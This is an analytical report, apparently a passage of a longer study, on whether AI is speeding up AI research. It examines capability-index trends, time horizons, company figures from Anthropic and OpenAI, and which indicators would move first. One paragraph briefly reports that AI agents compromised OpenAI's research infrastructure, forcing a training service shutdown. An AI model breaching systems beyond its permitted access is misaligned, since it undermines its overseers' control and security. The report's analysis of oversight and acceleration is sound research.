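The gain per point can also be estimated from company accounts instead of surveys. If a company divides its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on running AI models shows how strongly research effort responds to additional AI labour. Older data suggest that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. To reach the threshold, where one point raises research effort by 15 per cent, a company would have to spend just over half of its research budget on running AI models if a point is worth 30 per cent more AI labour, and all of it if a point is worth 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share, but they think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The 15 to 30 per cent range is also shaky, because it combines two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

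### Whether capability curves are bending upwards

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a clear acceleration in April 2024, when the best ECI score began to rise about 90 per cent faster. Growth in a second measure, the time horizon, sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon by how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

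Feedback from AI research is an unlikely cause of the 2024 bend. The bend came ten months before the release of Claude Code, and the evidence that AI made engineers faster was still mixed at the time of that release. Epoch AI notes that the bend roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with more reinforcement learning. A new training method raises the growth rate once, much as pulling out a control rod does, whereas feedback would keep raising it.

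The trend may have bent a second time in 2026. In September, Epoch AI put the rise since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of November 2025, scored 154, give or take a few points. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a record that Epoch AI described as ahead of the earlier trend. The 20-point rise is about 6 points more than that trend would give.

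Growing computing power could account for much of this. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that pace has held, larger runs alone would add nine or ten points a year at 4.5 points per doubling, about two-thirds of the trend. A run two and a half times the expected size would add the six extra points. Outsiders can't check this, because little data on training runs since 2024 is public.

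*Over eight months of progress in two* suggests a cause of this kind for an earlier jump in ECI scores, that of Claude Mythos Preview. Leaked information indicated that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If so, progress may slow again in later models as computing returns to its trend. The analysis adds that Anthropic's own ECI scores may be higher than Epoch AI's because the company may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

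The same arithmetic casts doubt on the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress, which would put AI research above the threshold. Together with larger training runs, a tenfold gain in efficiency should have raised the ECI by 24 or 25 points a year, but the observed rise was 14. A threefold gain should have raised it by 16 to 18, which is much closer.

Time horizons are also rising, but they are getting harder to measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a doubling time of about four months, down from seven. That is a larger change than the 40 per cent speed-up that Epoch AI found, which would have reduced seven months to five. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's result that Mythos Preview has a time horizon of at least 16 hours, which is near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Beyond that limit, growth could speed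 up or slow down without METR's tests detecting it.

### What the choice of scale does

A logarithmic scale turns exponential growth into a straight line. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which every 400 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so those odds have grown exponentially. This weakens Thorstad's use of chess as evidence of diminishing returns.

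The ECI behaves similarly. Steady growth in training computing adds points at a steady rate, so a straight line on the index is consistent with exponential growth in efficiency. The size of a point is a convention. If Epoch AI made each point half as large, a doubling of computing would add nine points instead of 4.5. The threshold would then be about 7.5 per cent per point and the estimated gain about 4.5 per cent, so the comparison between them would not change.

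However, if each doubling of efficiency began to add fewer points, efficiency could accelerate while capability did not. Cunningham and colleagues consider this unlikely so far, because points per doubling have stayed nearly constant over a very wide range of training compute.

Time horizons, by contrast, can exaggerate steady progress. Suppose a model has a 4 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. It completes about half of its 17-hour tasks, so its time horizon is about 17 hours. If the error rate drops by one percentage point every three months, the time horizon rises from 17 hours to 23, 34 and 69, then becomes infinite at the end of the year, when the error rate reaches zero. The time horizon follows an almost perfect hyperbola even though the error rate falls in a straight line.

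Ord points out that an infinite time horizon on METR's measure would mean only that a model could do the kinds of tasks in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. The model might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or coming up with original ideas. Another model might do the same tasks with far less computing. Ord adds that a singularity would require each round of research to become much shorter, which a longer time horizon is unlikely to achieve.

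Scores on benchmarks that measure the share of tasks a model solves must level off at 100 per cent. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research, scores rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to the top of the scale in 15 months, according to Anthropic. After that, the benchmark could not measure further progress.

All these measures also mix skills that feed back into AI research with skills that don't. The loop needs only the ability to improve algorithms, and Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow ability could accelerate well before broader ones. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. This result is evidence about general usefulness, but a model could fail such a test and still find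 better training methods.

### What the companies report

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). Anthropic bases the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people still supervise the work.

This figure measures how much work was delegated, not how much research sped up. If Claude had finished its 26 per cent instantly and everything else had taken as long as before, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger if Claude did work that people wouldn't otherwise have had time for, and smaller if people spent much of the saved time checking its work. The share also can't exceed 100 per cent, so it would stop rising once research was fully automated, even if research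 kept accelerating.

Anthropic's code output has grown much more than its research has sped up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold increase in lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

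That statement is more useful for the 15 per cent condition than the survey of staff, because it concerns research as a whole. If speed rises in proportion to research productivity, a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Some of the difference arises because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, though nobody knows how much they wait. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the observed fourfold gain in staff productivity, or roughly a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research itself guesses that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough, in which case a genuine fourfold gain would already have made progress almost twice as fast.

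OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents' total running time was still less than the staff's working time. The figure counts every eight hours of running time as a workday, regardless of what the agent achieves. An agent that learned to finish the same task in half the time would therefore contribute half as much to the figure.

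OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since January 2025, and they posted fewer questions in an internal channel for technical help. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, which would allow more experiments even without agents. People intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output.

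Such figures can also fall for reasons unrelated to feedback. In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a training service after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and the computing used for reinforcement learning dropped sharply. In August, the company further restricted work on its Astra model, but about 85 per cent of the computing this freed went to other models. A chart of Astra's training alone would have greatly overstated the slowdown in research.

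METR, which has seen more of the evidence than most outsiders, agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Readers can check little of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain what it meant, so publishing it would not have settled whether research had crossed the acceleration threshold.

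### Choosing the next experiment

A shortage of computing power matters less if AI can learn more from each experiment. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the company's researchers at difficult points in real projects. Claude did so 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web. Because the test used only difficult points, Claude's advantage across a whole project may be smaller.

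The result also does not show how much computing the better choices save. Suppose research productivity rises in proportion to what researchers learn from each unit of experimental computing, and the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year. The amount learned per unit would then have to double about every four months to meet the 15 per cent condition.

A company also gains nothing from this skill until it lets AI choose experiments. In August, OpenAI's agents still did very little high-level planning. If companies start delegating those choices, research productivity could rise quickly without a new model, because current models already have some of the skill.

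### Reporting generation times

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns mostly from text) and for later reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. Doubling times alone can't show whether generation times are getting shorter.

The reported time would have to run from an improvement to the first use of the resulting model in research, as the delay in Burtsev's model does. The length of the training run alone would leave out testing and deployment. Public release dates are a poor substitute because companies use new models internally before releasing them.

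Two companies could both gain 14 points a year while one completes two rounds and the other twelve. Their ECI curves would look almost alike, but the company with monthly rounds could use each improvement five months sooner and might be able to accelerate more. The generation time has to be reported with the gain per round, because a company could halve the length of its rounds by putting half as much improvement into each new model, which would leave the growth rate, (k − 1)/τ, about the same.

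OpenAI's snapshot doesn't include a generation time, and neither do the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Those measures are the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing. The third could help fill the gap in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate if it separates computing used to run AI researchers from computing used for experiments.

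### Which indicators would move first

The table ranks the main indicators by how early each would probably respond if better AI began to speed up research more strongly. This order is a judgement because nobody has yet observed such a change from start to finish.

| Indicator | When it would move | How easily it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' running time, amount of code | As soon as staff use AI more | Very easily: more activity may bring little progress |
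| Skill at choosing experiments | When a better model arrives, perhaps before staff rely on it | Fairly easily: better choices may save little computing |
| Share of research led by AI | As staff hand over whole projects | Easily: it measures delegation and stops at 100% |
| Research productivity gained per ECI point | Once staff have worked with a new model | Least, if the company runs a controlled trial; easily, if it asks staff to guess |
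| Generation time | When a full round takes less time | Moderately: shorter rounds may achieve less |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, allowing for staff and chips | After one or more rounds | Moderately: it relies on estimates of training computing |
| ECI and time-horizon trends | Last, once the gains add up | Easily: larger training runs and the choice of scale can bend the curve |

The productivity gain per point is the most valuable of these because it comes closest to measuring the multiplication factor itself, and a company could have a first estimate within weeks of introducing a model. Cunningham and colleagues ask for randomised trials that measure how much an improvement in capability adds to productivity. They also want to know how well extra labour can replace experimental computing. Companies could test this by giving teams different amounts of each, though this would slow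 some teams down. An easier test would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Easier still, companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The answers would be rough. But if managers expected little from twice the researchers and much from twice the computing, that would suggest that more AI labour alone would not sustain an acceleration.
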